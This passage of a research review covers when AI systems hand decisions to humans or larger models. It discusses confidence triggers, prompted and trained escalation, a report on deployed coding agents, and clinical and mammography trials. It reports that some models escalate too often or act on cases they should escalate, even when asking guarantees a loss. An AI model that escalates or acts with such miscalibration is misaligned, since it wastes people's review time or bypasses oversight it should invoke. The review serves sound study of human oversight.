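ReDAct, from Piatrashyn and colleagues, hands over individual actions during a task to a larger model rather than a person. To set its budget threshold, the researchers ran the small model alone on 100 practice tasks and chose the value that would have led to about five handovers per task.

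They then tested the system on 400 simulated household tasks. Qwen3-80B alone completed 68.3% of them. With a perplexity trigger that passed about 15% of steps to GPT-5.2, the pair completed 80.8%, about the same as GPT-5.2 alone at 78.3%. When the same share of steps was passed at random, the pair completed 77.0%. Most of the gain came from having a stronger model take some of the steps, and choosing those steps by uncertainty added about four percentage points.

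The handovers were concentrated late in the household tasks, because the small model became less and less certain once a run had gone wrong. By then there was more to repair. Late handovers are less harmful in a simulation than in the clinic, where the letter may already have been sent. The number of handovers can also drift from the budget, because each action by the larger model changes the small model's next input and therefore its later uncertainty. Piatrashyn and colleagues found that this effect was small and suggest adjusting the threshold during a trial period with handovers switched on.

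### Estimating success while the model writes

A system can also monitor the signal during a single answer and hand over before the answer is complete. Shaikh (2026), in *Knowing When to Ask for Help*, calls this Bayesian self-escalation. Here too, the system hands over to a larger model.

The method learns from past answers how common each level of entropy is when the small model later succeeds and when it later fails, rather than treating entropy itself as a probability. It then uses the entropy of each new token to update the estimated chance of success. Suppose that chance starts at 60%, which is odds of 1.5 to 1. If the next token's entropy is twice as common in failures as in successes, the odds halve to 0.75 to 1, and the chance falls to 43%. Like a probe, the method is still a trigger, because it learns only about the small model's own success.

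If the only alternative to handing over is to finish the answer, the small model should hand over at token $t$ when

$$B_t < q - \frac{\gamma}{L} + \frac{(T-t)\,\kappa}{L}$$

$B_t$ is the estimated chance of success, $q$ the receiver's accuracy, $\gamma$ the penalty for a handover and $L$ the loss from a wrong answer. $T$ is the length of the answer in tokens, and $\kappa$ is the penalty for writing each token. At the last token, the final term disappears and the formula becomes Chow's rule for a receiver who can be wrong.

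This rule ignores what the system could learn by waiting. In a simulation with 40 tokens, the receiver was right 90% of the time. The loss was 1 for a wrong answer, 0.15 for a handover and 0.002 for each token, which gave the rule a starting threshold of 0.828. The small model's average success rate was 60%, so the rule handed over 62% of queries after a single token. A better policy works backwards from the last token, comparing the loss from handing over at each point with the expected loss from seeing one more token. Its threshold stayed between 0.02 and 0.08 until the end, when it jumped to 0.75. Compared with the rule, this policy raised accuracy from 93.4% to 96.0% and cut the share of queries handed over from 68% to 40%.

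Shaikh also tested a simpler version, with one fixed threshold, on 257 programming tasks. A 1.5-billion-parameter model wrote the code and could hand over to a 7-billion-parameter model. The estimate's AUROC rose from 0.51 at the start of an answer to 0.76 at the end. Entropy at a single moment was less reliable, because the entropy gap between failures and successes shrank and briefly reversed between 25% and 55% of the way through.

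With a threshold of 0.5, the system handed over 37% of tasks, on average 29% of the way through. It solved 74.7% of tasks, up from 62.3% for the small model alone, and generated about as many tokens. Waiting for each answer to finish before deciding gave about the same accuracy but took 41% more tokens than the small model alone. The tokens saved by handing over early would matter less if the receiver were a person, whose time costs far more than a few hundred tokens. If a written answer has no effect until someone uses it, the system could wait until the end, when the signal is better.

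Confident mistakes remain a problem. In the simulation, Shaikh gave some failing answers the same signals as successes. As the share of failures with these signals rose to 30%, accuracy fell from 95.2% to 85.7%. The handover rate also fell, from 47% to 37%, even though the system was making more mistakes.

### Finding the step where help works

A signal can identify a failing run without showing where to step in. Li, Duan and colleagues (2026), in *From Uncertainty to Action*, separated the two by replaying 1,864 recorded runs. At every step except the last, they tried four kinds of help, all from language models, such as a critic's feedback or an action chosen by a stronger model. They then let the agent continue to the end, producing about 82,000 alternative endings.

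In tasks that involved writing code for simulated apps, 14 uncertainty signals together identified failing runs with an AUROC of up to 0.73, but no signal reliably found the step where help would work. For one kind of help, the researchers compared each signal's ranking of the steps with a ranking by measured benefit. P(True) matched best, with a median rank correlation of only 0.15. For one of the two agents, it was among the weakest signals at identifying failing runs, so a designer choosing by AUROC would probably have rejected it.

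When the researchers helped at a random step of a run that would have succeeded anyway, the average score fell by up to 0.14 for one agent and 0.32 for the other, on a scale from 0 to 1.

Li and colleagues then trained a rule to predict how much getting help at each step would change the final score. Its training target resembles that of the post-hoc rule that predicts the difference between two parties' accuracies. They set its threshold to limit how often it disturbed successful runs. The trained rule beat the best of five existing uncertainty triggers, including ReDAct's, in 11 of 12 settings, by 2.9 percentage points on average.

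Some of the largest gains depended on returning to an earlier step, which an agent can't do after an irreversible action such as sending a real letter. On household tasks, one agent succeeded 52.5% of the time without help. When the system could review a finished run and return to an earlier step, ReDAct's trigger raised this to 64.9% and the trained rule raised it to 78.4%. When the system had to decide during the run, the trigger reached 69.4% and the trained rule 71.1%.

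The training data would also be hard to collect if the help came from people. The researchers tried each kind of help at about 11 steps per run. To learn where a doctor's help works, a clinic would need a doctor to step into the same run about 11 times, each time without being influenced by the other attempts.

### Leaving the decision to the model

The simplest design is to ask the model whether to act or escalate. DosSantos DiSorbo and Ju tested this with eight models, one smaller and one larger from each of four families. Four tasks came from records of human decisions: whether a guest kept a hotel booking, whether a lender approved a loan, whether readers judged a comment toxic, and which of two films a viewer preferred. A fifth task used moral dilemmas about self-driving cars.

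Each test had two turns. In the first, the model read a case and made a prediction. It also received a hint about how predictable such cases were, for example that lenders had approved 91% of applicants with a credit score above 700. In the second, the model saw its prediction and chose either to implement it or to escalate to a human. The researchers varied the accuracy in the hint and estimated the level at which each model would escalate half the time.

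| Model | Accuracy at which it escalated half the time |
|---|---|
| GPT-5-mini | 53% |
| Qwen3.5-9B | 56% |
| Qwen3.5-397B | 81% |
| Mistral Small 24B | 85% |
| GPT-5-nano | 91% |
| Llama 4 Maverick | 92% |
| Llama 3.3 70B | over 100% |
| Mixtral 8x7B | over 100% |

A low threshold means that the model acts readily, and a high one means that it tends to escalate. A threshold above 100% means that the fitted line never fell to 50% escalation, even at perfect accuracy. Every model escalated less as the stated accuracy rose, but their thresholds differed widely. Neither size nor family predicted the threshold. Replacing GPT-5-nano with GPT-5-mini would lower it by 38 percentage points with the same prompt.

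This version of the prompt gave no costs, so none of these thresholds is wrong in itself. But if a mistake were as bad as four handovers, as in the earlier example, the right threshold would be 75%. GPT-5-mini would then act on many cases it should escalate, and GPT-5-nano would escalate many it should handle.

The researchers also removed the hint to infer each model's estimate of its own accuracy from how often it escalated. If a model escalates 30% of cases both without a hint and with a hint that gives an accuracy of 85%, its inferred estimate is 85%. By this measure, the models were overconfident in 201 of 304 combinations of model and case type (66%). Their average estimates ranged from 76% to 97%, while their actual accuracy averaged 75% to 80%. The inferred estimates would be off if removing the hint also made a model more or less cautious.

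Overconfident models were not consistently more willing to act without escalating. Mixtral 8x7B estimated its own accuracy at 97%, the highest of any model, but was also among the models most inclined to escalate. A designer therefore has to measure both overconfidence and willingness to escalate. On the moral dilemmas, the models escalated between 68% and 100% of cases, and the hint made little difference.

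The study tests only some of the premises. It counted the humans' decision as the correct answer, so the person who received a case could not be wrong. Each task was also a single yes-or-no prediction, so errors could not accumulate as they can over a longer run.

### Stating the cost and allowing more reasoning

DosSantos DiSorbo and Ju then told two models that a wrong action cost four times as much as escalating. They also varied how much the models could reason before answering. The table gives the share of cases in which each model made the choice with the lower expected cost.

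| Prompt | Qwen3.5-9B | GPT-5-mini |
|---|---|---|
| Accuracy hint only | 62.0% | 64.7% |
| With the cost stated | 63.9% | 75.8% |
| With more reasoning | 61.9% | 73.2% |
| With both | 78.8% | 87.1% |

For Qwen3.5-9B, neither change helped much alone, but together they raised the score by 16.8 points. GPT-5-mini improved with either change alone, perhaps because even its lowest setting allows some reasoning. The runs with more reasoning used 50 cases per condition instead of 250, so their results are less precise.

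The prompt contained the accuracy, and the right choice was to escalate whenever it was below 75%. One line of code making this comparison would have scored 100%, higher than even the best result.

### Does escalation follow confidence?

The hint in those experiments replaced the model's own confidence with a number in the prompt. Kumaran, Daw and colleagues (2026), in *Causal Evidence that Language Models use Confidence to Drive Behavior*, studied the model's internal confidence instead. They recorded four models' confidence on 1,000 factual questions with four options each, then repeated the questions with a fifth option, to decline. A model's confidence in the first round predicted whether it declined in the second, with an effect about ten times as large as that of the other predictors they tested, such as the question's topic.

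Confidence and declining could be correlated because something else, such as an unfamiliar name, lowers confidence and also makes the model decline. The researchers therefore tested whether changing confidence changes how often one model, Gemma 3 27B, declines. They averaged its activations over 25 high-confidence questions and over 25 low-confidence questions, took the difference, and added a small multiple of it to the model's activations while it read new questions. The model declined less often when pushed towards high confidence and more often when pushed towards low confidence.

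This is good evidence that confidence helps cause the decision, but the added activations may also have acted partly on the option to decline, because the researchers had sorted the questions by the gap between the model's confidence in its best answer and its probability of declining. In their analysis, shifts in confidence accounted for most of the effect. The models could also follow an instruction to decline below a given confidence level, and they declined more or less often as the researchers changed that level.

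*Language models seek help despite guaranteed score losses in question answering* (You, Jia and colleagues, 2026) tested whether models consult an expert, rather than whether they decline to answer. For each of 2,291 multiple-choice questions, seven open-weight models could answer or consult an expert that existed only as a description in the prompt. The study used 54 combinations of the expert's stated accuracy and the point penalty for asking. A correct answer earned one point whether it came from the model or the expert, so by the earlier threshold rule, a model should ask when its confidence is below the expert's accuracy minus the penalty.

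All seven models asked more often when their confidence was low, in line with the earlier study. With no waiting cost, they asked on 38% to 98% of the tenth of questions they were least confident about, and on 0% to 52% of the tenth they were most confident about.

The models largely ignored the expert's accuracy and the penalty for asking. Raising the expert's stated accuracy from 60% to 95% should have increased asking by 42 to 72 percentage points, depending on the model, but the actual changes ranged from a fall of 4.3 percentage points to a rise of 5.6. When the waiting penalty reached 1.5 points, a model that asked scored −0.5 even if the expert was correct, which is worse than the zero it would score for answering wrongly by itself. The models still asked on 20.8% to 94.1% of questions.

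Introducing a waiting cost of 0.1 points, which should have discouraged asking, made four of the seven models ask 12 to 14 percentage points more often. The wording may partly explain this, because five of the seven also asked more when the prompt merely added that the expert would reply after 0 seconds, at no cost.

These seven models were fairly small and had their reasoning mode switched off, so the weakness may be less severe in an agent that reasons first. But it also appeared in a wider test of 46 models from nine developers, where 16 still asked on more than half of the questions when asking guaranteed a loss.

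The two studies are compatible. A model's confidence influences whether it asks for help, much as it would with a trigger, but the prompted models don't properly adjust their threshold to the cost of a handover and the accuracy of the person who receives it.

### Training a model to escalate

DosSantos DiSorbo and Ju fine-tuned Qwen3.5-9B on written examples that work out the expected cost of acting from the accuracy given in the hint, then compare it with the cost of escalating. They trained it on three of the four main tasks, using six cost ratios between 2 and 50. The model then chose correctly in 98.3% to 100% of cases, including on the film task, which it had not seen in training.

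The model had still learned only to do arithmetic with a number in the prompt. Without that hint, it made up an accuracy, usually between 75% and 85%, and its score on the two tasks tested fell to about 84%. Even that score overstates its ability, because the exact figure doesn't matter at some cost ratios. At a ratio of 50, the threshold is 98%, so any of the invented figures leads to escalation, and at a ratio of 2, the threshold is 50%, so any of them leads to action. At a ratio of 4, where the exact figure does matter, the score fell to between 48% and 68%.

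You et al. used a target closer to what a deployed agent needs. They trained three models to compare the expert's expected score with their own confidence, which the researchers had measured beforehand and corrected with temperature scaling. On new questions, training recovered 59% to 87% of the points the models had been losing by choosing poorly when to ask.

However, the trained models became less consistent. A free expert who is right 80% of the time is worth the same as one who is right 90% of the time and costs 0.1 points, so a model should treat the two alike. A measure of inconsistency across such pairs rose from 0.05–0.10 before training to 0.11–0.31 afterwards. One of the three models also made worse choices than it had before training when the waiting cost was higher than any it had been trained on. A clinic that trained an agent this way would need to retest it whenever the clinic's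 costs changed.

### External triggers, prompts and training compared

| | External trigger | Prompted self-escalation | Trained escalation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Source of the threshold | The designer sets it on sample runs | The model's habits, which vary widely | The costs and accuracies in the training examples |
| Requirements | Usually token probabilities or extra queries | A prompt | Access for fine-tuning and labelled cases |
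| Response to a new handover cost | Exact, once the designer moves the cut-off | Weak or even reversed without reasoning | Good within the trained range, uncertain outside it |
| Reasons for stopping | Only what the signal measures | Anything the model can put into words | Mostly those in the training examples |

None of the three reliably stops a mistake that leaves the model confident.

You et al. had eight models answer 2,000 trivia questions or pass them to a larger model, Qwen3-32B. With both models' answers held fixed, an external rule that compared a model's confidence with Qwen3-32B's accuracy minus the cost of escalating earned 0.18 to 0.27 more points per question than the models' own decisions.

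This is strong evidence for doing the cost calculation outside the model, but not for a confidence trigger. The researchers also tried a rule that used the model's average accuracy instead of its stated confidence on each question. For a given price and expert, that rule sends either every question to the expert or none, yet it did just as well. The models' stated confidence on individual questions therefore added nothing.

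Putting the calculation in the prompt made the models' own answers less accurate, a side effect that an external rule avoids. In tests on three models, adding a table with the model's confidence and the expert's expected score lowered accuracy by 6 to 36 percentage points in one set of conditions.

Self-escalation can still catch problems that may not show up in an agent's token probabilities, such as a missing password or a request that makes no sense. These tests don't measure that advantage. A designer can combine the two approaches by letting the agent ask for help at any point and adding an external trigger for cases where it doesn't.

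### How often deployed agents stop to ask

Anthropic's *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (2026) reports on real use, mostly of Claude Code, the company's programming agent. Across 500,000 sessions, Claude Code asked for clarification more than twice as often on the most complex tasks as on the simplest. On complex tasks it also stopped to ask more often than its users interrupted it.

Only some of these stops reflect doubt. Claude itself classified the reasons for stopping in a sample of completed turns. The most common was offering the user a choice between approaches (35%), followed by gathering test results or other diagnostic information (21%), clarifying a vague request (13%), requesting missing passwords or access (12%), and seeking approval before an action (11%).

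Anthropic interprets the increase in stops with complexity as a sign that the model has some awareness of its own uncertainty, but cautions that it may stop at the wrong moments or ask unnecessary questions. Product features such as a planning mode may also affect the number of stops. The experiments on guaranteed losses give another reason for caution, since a model can ask more when it is less confident and still ask far too often or too rarely. Judging the stops would require knowing what would have happened without them, as in the replayed runs.

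The same report examined nearly a million individual actions by agents that other companies had built on Anthropic's models. About 0.8% appeared to be irreversible, such as sending an email to a customer. If that share is roughly right, a company that required a person's approval for every irreversible action would need about eight reviews per 1,000 actions. Under that rule, the clinic's letter would need a staff member's approval however confident the agent was.

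## What happens to the person who receives the cases

The fourth premise behind a confidence trigger is that handing over a case doesn't change how well the person decides it. Most of the studies with recorded human answers rely on this assumption, because people gave those answers while working through every case.

A person's accuracy on deferred cases can fall below their average because the cases are harder, because the person may treat a case differently when a model has passed it on, or both. A clinic can measure only the first effect from old records. Suppose a doctor's old grades were right on 90% of all photographs but only 78% of those a trigger would have deferred. After the clinic switches deferral on, the doctor is right on 70% of the deferred photographs. The clinic could have predicted the drop to 78% from its records, but it would have needed a live test to measure the further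 drop of 8 points.

### What the wrong average costs

Suppose a mistake is as bad as four handovers, and the trigger defers 100 photographs on which the model would be right 55% of the time. The table shows how the value of deferring them depends on the doctor's accuracy.

| | Doctor right on 90% | Doctor right on 78% | Doctor right on 70% |
|---|---|---|---|
| Best threshold | 65% | 53% | 45% |
| Errors removed | 35 | 23 | 15 |
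| Net saving, measured in handovers | 40 | −8 | −40 |
| Most that one review is worth, in handovers | 1.4 | 0.92 | 0.6 |

A clinic that relied on the 90% average would expect a net gain equivalent to avoiding ten mistakes, but it would have a net loss of the same size. Deferral would still raise accuracy by removing 15 errors, but that benefit would be smaller than the burden of the reviews.

The person's accuracy can also change because the mix of correct answers differs between the deferred cases and the full set. Suppose a doctor spots 70% of diseased eyes and correctly clears 95% of healthy ones. If 20% of all photographs show disease, the doctor is right on 90% of them (0.2 × 0.70 + 0.8 × 0.95). If 60% of the deferred photographs show disease, the same doctor is right on only 80% of those, even if they are no harder to read.

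### Telling people that the model deferred

In *Role of Human-AI Interaction in Selective Prediction*, Bondi, Koster and colleagues (2021) tested whether people's accuracy depends on what they know about the handover. Participants judged whether photographs from motion-triggered cameras in the Serengeti contained an animal. The researchers used volunteers' earlier labels to choose a range of model scores to defer, which covered about 1% of images. The model was right on 97.2% of all images and an individual volunteer on 96.1%, but the model was right on only 57.7% of the deferred images.

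The researchers then recruited 198 people online and showed each of them 80 deferred images: 20 with no message, 20 with a note that the model had deferred, 20 with the model's guess, and 20 with both. With no message, they were right on 58.4% of images. This is far below the volunteers' 96.1%, but the people were also different, and the images were a special selection, half of which the model had got wrong.

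The note about deferral, shown alone, raised accuracy to 61.9%. Bondi and colleagues suspect that people expected a difficult image and concentrated harder. Showing the model's guess lowered accuracy from 60.2% to 57.8% on average. When people saw only the guess, their accuracy fell 8.7 points on images the model got wrong and rose 5.1 points on images it got right. Even without the guess, people tended to agree with the model's correct answers, so showing them a correct guess could help less.

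People also struggled with the same images as the model. Without seeing the model's guess, they were right on 66.3% of the images it had classified correctly and 50.5% of those it had misclassified. If these rates hold for the model's actual mix of deferred images, people would be right on about 60%, only two points more than the model. Deferring 1% of images would then raise overall accuracy by about 0.02 points. A designer who assumed people would keep their average accuracy of 96.1% would expect a gain of nearly 0.4 points.

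### Clinicians who miss more treatments

A notice of deferral had a worse effect in a medical experiment. In *Selective Prediction Reduces the Negative Effects of Automation Bias Overall*, Jabbour, Fouhey and colleagues (2025) asked 259 clinicians to treat written cases based on real hospital patients with acute respiratory failure. Pneumonia, heart failure and chronic lung disease can cause it, alone or together, and each needs its own treatment. An AI system scored every patient separately for each cause.

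Each clinician treated three patients without AI and then six with it. About half saw all the scores. For the rest, the system hid every wrong prediction and showed a message that the model was deferring to them. It also hid a few correct predictions, about 11% of those withheld. The researchers used the known diagnoses to decide what to hide, so the results don't depend on how well a confidence signal finds errors. The table covers only the conditions for which the system would withhold its prediction.

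| | Correct treatment decisions | Needed treatments missed | Unneeded treatments given |
|---|---|---|---|
| No AI | 62% | 31% | 40% |
| Prediction shown | 50% | 41% | 55% |
| Prediction withheld | 55% | 42% | 41% |

Hiding the wrong predictions removed the extra unneeded treatments, but clinicians still missed about 11 more of every 100 needed treatments than they did without AI. That rise was statistically significant, while the fall in accuracy from 62% to 55% was not. A hospital that looked only at accuracy could overlook the rise, even though missing a needed treatment may do more harm than giving an unneeded one.

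Clinicians may have taken the message to mean that the patient didn't have the condition, even though they had to confirm beforehand that it didn't mean this. The scores still displayed may also have drawn their attention to the other causes. Missed treatments rose by 13 points among clinicians who had never used such a tool in practice and by 2 points among those who had. Jabbour and colleagues did not test that difference statistically, and the two groups also differed in age and profession. The cases without AI always came first, so tiredness could also explain some of the change.

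Each camera image needed only one answer, so when the model deferred, the screen showed no other predictions to distract people. This may be why the notice helped with those images. A clinic whose model checks each photograph for several diseases is closer to the hospital experiment, and should count missed diseases separately when it tests its system.

### Letting people choose what to hand over

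An organisation could let its staff decide which cases to give to the model, instead of using a trigger. *Cognitive challenges in human-AI collaboration* (Fügener, Grahl and colleagues, 2019) compared people delegating to a model with the model delegating to people, using 100 photographs with ten possible labels each. The participants were 449 online workers, and the model was an image network that reported a confidence for each answer.

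| Arrangement | Accuracy |
|---|---|
| People alone | 71.7% |
| Network alone | 77.0% |
| People choose which images to give to the network | 74.0% |
| Network gives its low-confidence images to people | 87.0% |
| Perfect division | 89.9% |

The network handed people every image on which its confidence was below 71.7%, their average accuracy. This is Chow's rule for a handover that carries no penalty of its own. The rule suited the network because its average confidence, 76.9%, nearly matched its accuracy, 77%. This untrained trigger therefore achieved about three quarters of the possible gain over the network alone. It also helped on low-resolution images, where the network's accuracy fell to 54% and people's was 48%, but together they reached about 63%.

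The 87% is good evidence that people can be right where a network is unsure, but it doesn't test the fourth premise. The people in that condition labelled all 100 images without any AI, and the researchers combined their answers with the network's afterwards. The participants didn't know which images counted as handovers, and none of them spent an hour looking only at difficult ones.

When people chose which images to hand over to the network, they did no better than the network alone. In a follow-up experiment to find out why, 453 people rated their certainty from 1 to 4. Their certainty tracked the images' actual difficulty on easier images, but not on images that fewer than 70% of people could label. Advising people to hand over everything they rated below 4 raised the share they handed over from 13% to 34%, but accuracy rose only from 74.8% to 76.7%, a difference that could be due to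 chance. Making those handovers automatic gave an accuracy of 77.5%, about the same as the network alone. The 2022 journal version concludes that people were willing to use the AI but could not judge their own abilities well enough to delegate.

This also limits a safeguard a clinic might add to its trigger, a button that lets doctors send a photograph back to the model. Doctors may send back the wrong photographs, although they could know their limits in their speciality better than online workers know theirs with everyday pictures.

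A designer can also vary how much of the model's answer the person sees. Fügener, Walzner and Gupta (2025), in *Roles of Artificial Intelligence in Collaboration with Humans*, used a model of the problem and data on image classification to calculate the best use of limited staff time. In the best arrangements, the AI handled easy images alone and assisted people on images where the two were about equally accurate. People judged the hardest images without the AI's help. That fits the camera experiment, where showing people the model's guess did harm on the images it had deferred.

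### Queues and staff limits

Deferral also creates a queue. An earlier section gave the point at which a queue grows without end, but delays become long well before that. If cases arrive at random and one doctor reviews them at widely varying speeds, a standard formula gives the average time from a case's arrival to its decision:

$$W = \frac{1}{\mu - \lambda}$$

Here $\mu$ is the number of cases the doctor can review per hour and $\lambda$ is the number that arrive per hour. A doctor who can review 12 photographs an hour and receives 10 returns each decision after half an hour on average. If 11 arrive each hour, the average rises to an hour. In a clinic that takes 100 photographs an hour, raising the deferral rate from 10% to 11% therefore doubles the delay.

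With a fixed confidence threshold, the deferral rate can rise even though nobody has changed the threshold, for example when a new camera makes the model less certain. A clinic can prevent this by adjusting the threshold to keep the deferral rate constant, but the model will then keep some cases that it would have handed over under the old threshold.

A trained deferrer that chooses among several experts can overload the best one if it ignores workload. *Cost-Sensitive Learning to Defer to Multiple Experts with Workload Constraints* points out that if one expert outperforms the model and all the other experts, the ideal rule sends that expert every case. Adding a penalty for each expert during training can spread the work, but it can't account for who is on shift on a given day.

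The paper's alternative is to predict each expert's chance of being right on each case, then find the best overall assignment within that day's limits. Suppose two fraud analysts have time for one alert each. Ana has a 95% chance of being right on the first alert and 90% on the second, while Ben has 90% and 60%. If Ana gets the first alert because she is better at it, Ben gets the second, and together they make 1.55 right decisions on average. Swapping the alerts raises that average to 1.80. In tests with teams of nine simulated analysts, this method reduced the cost of errors by 8.4% on average compared with the alternatives. It needs only one analyst's answer for each past case, which is closer to the records a real fraud team keeps.

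### Fatigue over a session

People's accuracy also changes while they work. Mou and colleagues cite a mammography test with 197 radiologists in which specificity was 82.7% in the early morning and 71.7% in the late morning, a difference of about 110 more false alarms for every 1,000 healthy women. Among the 2,571 people who labeled pictures for CIFAR-10H, they found nine who had passed the attention checks but whose accuracy fell by more than 10 percentage points between the first and second halves of a session. Declines that large may therefore be rare in a short, easy task.

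Mou and colleagues built two deferrers that take this into account. One learns a separate deferral rule for each position in a session. The other uses a recurrent neural network, which carries information forward from case to case and takes as input whether the person's last checked answer was right. The table compares both with a standard trained deferrer on sequences of 50 pictures, using simulated experts that followed the accuracy curves of three real annotators.

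| Annotator | Standard deferrer | Separate rule for each position | Recurrent network |
|---|---|---|---|
| 454 | 90.4% | 93.8% | 93.7% |
| 1004 | 91.5% | 93.5% | 93.7% |
| 54 | 93.9% | 94.9% | 94.8% |

When the researchers replayed each annotator's 200 real answers instead, the recurrent network's gains were similar, at 3.8, 1.8 and 0.8 points. The 0.8-point gain is too small to distinguish from chance.

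Most of the benefit came from learning the usual pattern of a session. The recurrent network lost at most 0.36 points when it received no feedback about the person's answers. A clinic might therefore get some of this benefit from a trigger by lowering the trigger's threshold at hours when doctors tend to make more mistakes. The study doesn't test this, since it compares the new methods with a standard trained deferrer.

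Feedback helped more when the person departed from their usual pattern, with a gain of as much as 0.58 points when their accuracy temporarily dropped by 15 points. But feedback requires somebody to find out quickly whether the person was right. That is easy with labelled pictures but much harder in a clinic, where confirming a diagnosis may take weeks. The system also learns only from the cases it defers, so if it stops deferring to a tired doctor, it can't detect when the doctor has recovered.

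### Outdated knowledge of the person

Slower changes, such as training or a new member of staff, affect triggers and trained deferrers differently. Suppose a clinic has 500 photographs of type A and 500 of type B, and its model is right on 85% of each with the same confidence. Its doctor is right on 95% of type A and 75% of type B. A trained deferrer learns to send type A to the doctor, which makes 90% of all the decisions correct. A trigger can't distinguish the types, so at the same deferral rate it sends half of each, and 85% are correct. If a new doctor is instead right on 75% of type A and 95% of type B, accuracy with the deferrer falls to 80% until it is retrained, while accuracy with the trigger stays at 85%.

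| | Right with trained deferrer | Right with trigger |
|---|---|---|
| Original doctor | 900 | 850 |
| New doctor | 800 | 850 |

The trained deferrer goes from 50 more right answers than the trigger to 50 fewer, because it keeps sending type A cases to a doctor who is now worse at them than the model. The trigger doesn't use information about the doctor's strengths, so it can't become outdated in this way.

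If a doctor becomes less accurate on every type of case, a cost threshold and a trained deferrer both work less well. The clinic can correct the threshold by re-estimating the doctor's error rate from recent deferred cases. To update the deferrer, the clinic has to find out where the doctor's errors have changed, including on cases that the model now keeps, so it would have to send the doctor some of those cases too.

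### The Swedish mammography trial

Most of the experiments above used simulations or short online tasks. *Artificial intelligence-supported screen reading versus standard double reading*, by Lång, Josefsson and colleagues, reports how radiologists performed in a randomised trial in Sweden's breast screening programme. In the control group, two radiologists read every mammogram. In the other group, an AI system gave each mammogram a risk score from 1 to 10. One radiologist read those with scores of 1 to 9, and two read those with a score of 10.

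The score allocated human effort, much as in the triage framework of Raghu and colleagues, but at least one radiologist still read every mammogram. It measured the risk of cancer, not the model's uncertainty, but for most women the two rose together. Even among the 1.2% of women the system rated as highest risk, screening found cancer in only 28%, so a higher score usually meant a probability closer to 50%, where a yes-or-no answer is least certain.

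The final results cover about 106,000 women. *Interval cancer, sensitivity, and specificity* (Gommers, Hernström and colleagues, 2026) reports how many cancers screening found and how many were diagnosed between screenings (interval cancers). *Screening performance and characteristics of breast cancer* (Hernström, Josefsson and colleagues, 2025) reports detection rates and workload.

| | With AI | Two radiologists, no AI |
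|---|---|---|
| Share of cancers found at screening | 80.5% | 73.8% |
| Cancers found at screening, per 1,000 women | 6.4 | 5.0 |
| Interval cancers, per 1,000 women | 1.55 | 1.76 |
| Women without cancer correctly cleared | 98.5% | 98.5% |
| Readings by radiologists | 61,248 | 109,692 |

Radiologists made 44% fewer readings with AI, the same reduction as in the interim results, and screening found a larger share of the cancers. Interval cancers were 12% less common, but this difference was not statistically significant, and the data are compatible with anything from 35% fewer to 18% more. This met the trial's main goal of ruling out an increase of more than 20%.

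The extra cancers can't all be credited to triage, because the AI system also helped radiologists read the images. It marked suspicious areas on mammograms with scores of 8 to 10, and radiologists looked at these marks after a first reading without them. They also saw every risk score and were told to call back the women in the highest-risk 1% unless the finding was an obvious false alarm. Triage by itself would normally find slightly fewer cancers, because it gave most mammograms one reading instead of two. Lång and colleagues cite an estimate that a second reading finds 0.44 more cancers per 1,000 women. The marks, the visible scores or the instructions therefore probably account for much of the gain. Measuring the effect of triage separately would take a trial with another group in which the score set the number of readers but radiologists saw neither scores nor marks.

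The researchers expected a low score to make radiologists less likely to raise a false alarm and a high score to make them less likely to miss a cancer, and they designed the procedure to benefit from both effects. In the interim results, the false-positive rate was 1.5% in both groups, so the scores did not seem to make radiologists call back too many healthy women. But nearly all of the 16 radiologists had more than two years' experience in breast imaging, and all worked at one site. Lång and colleagues warn that radiologists could rely too much on the AI over time.

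The interim figures also suggest how many readings full deferral might save. Of the 244 cancers found with AI support, only six were among the 30,464 women with scores of 1 to 7. If the AI had cleared those women without a radiologist, the number of readings would have fallen by about another two thirds, but screening would have missed those six cancers. About one in 39 of the mammograms that radiologists read would then have shown cancer, instead of one in 164. The trial doesn't show how accurately radiologists would read this different mix.
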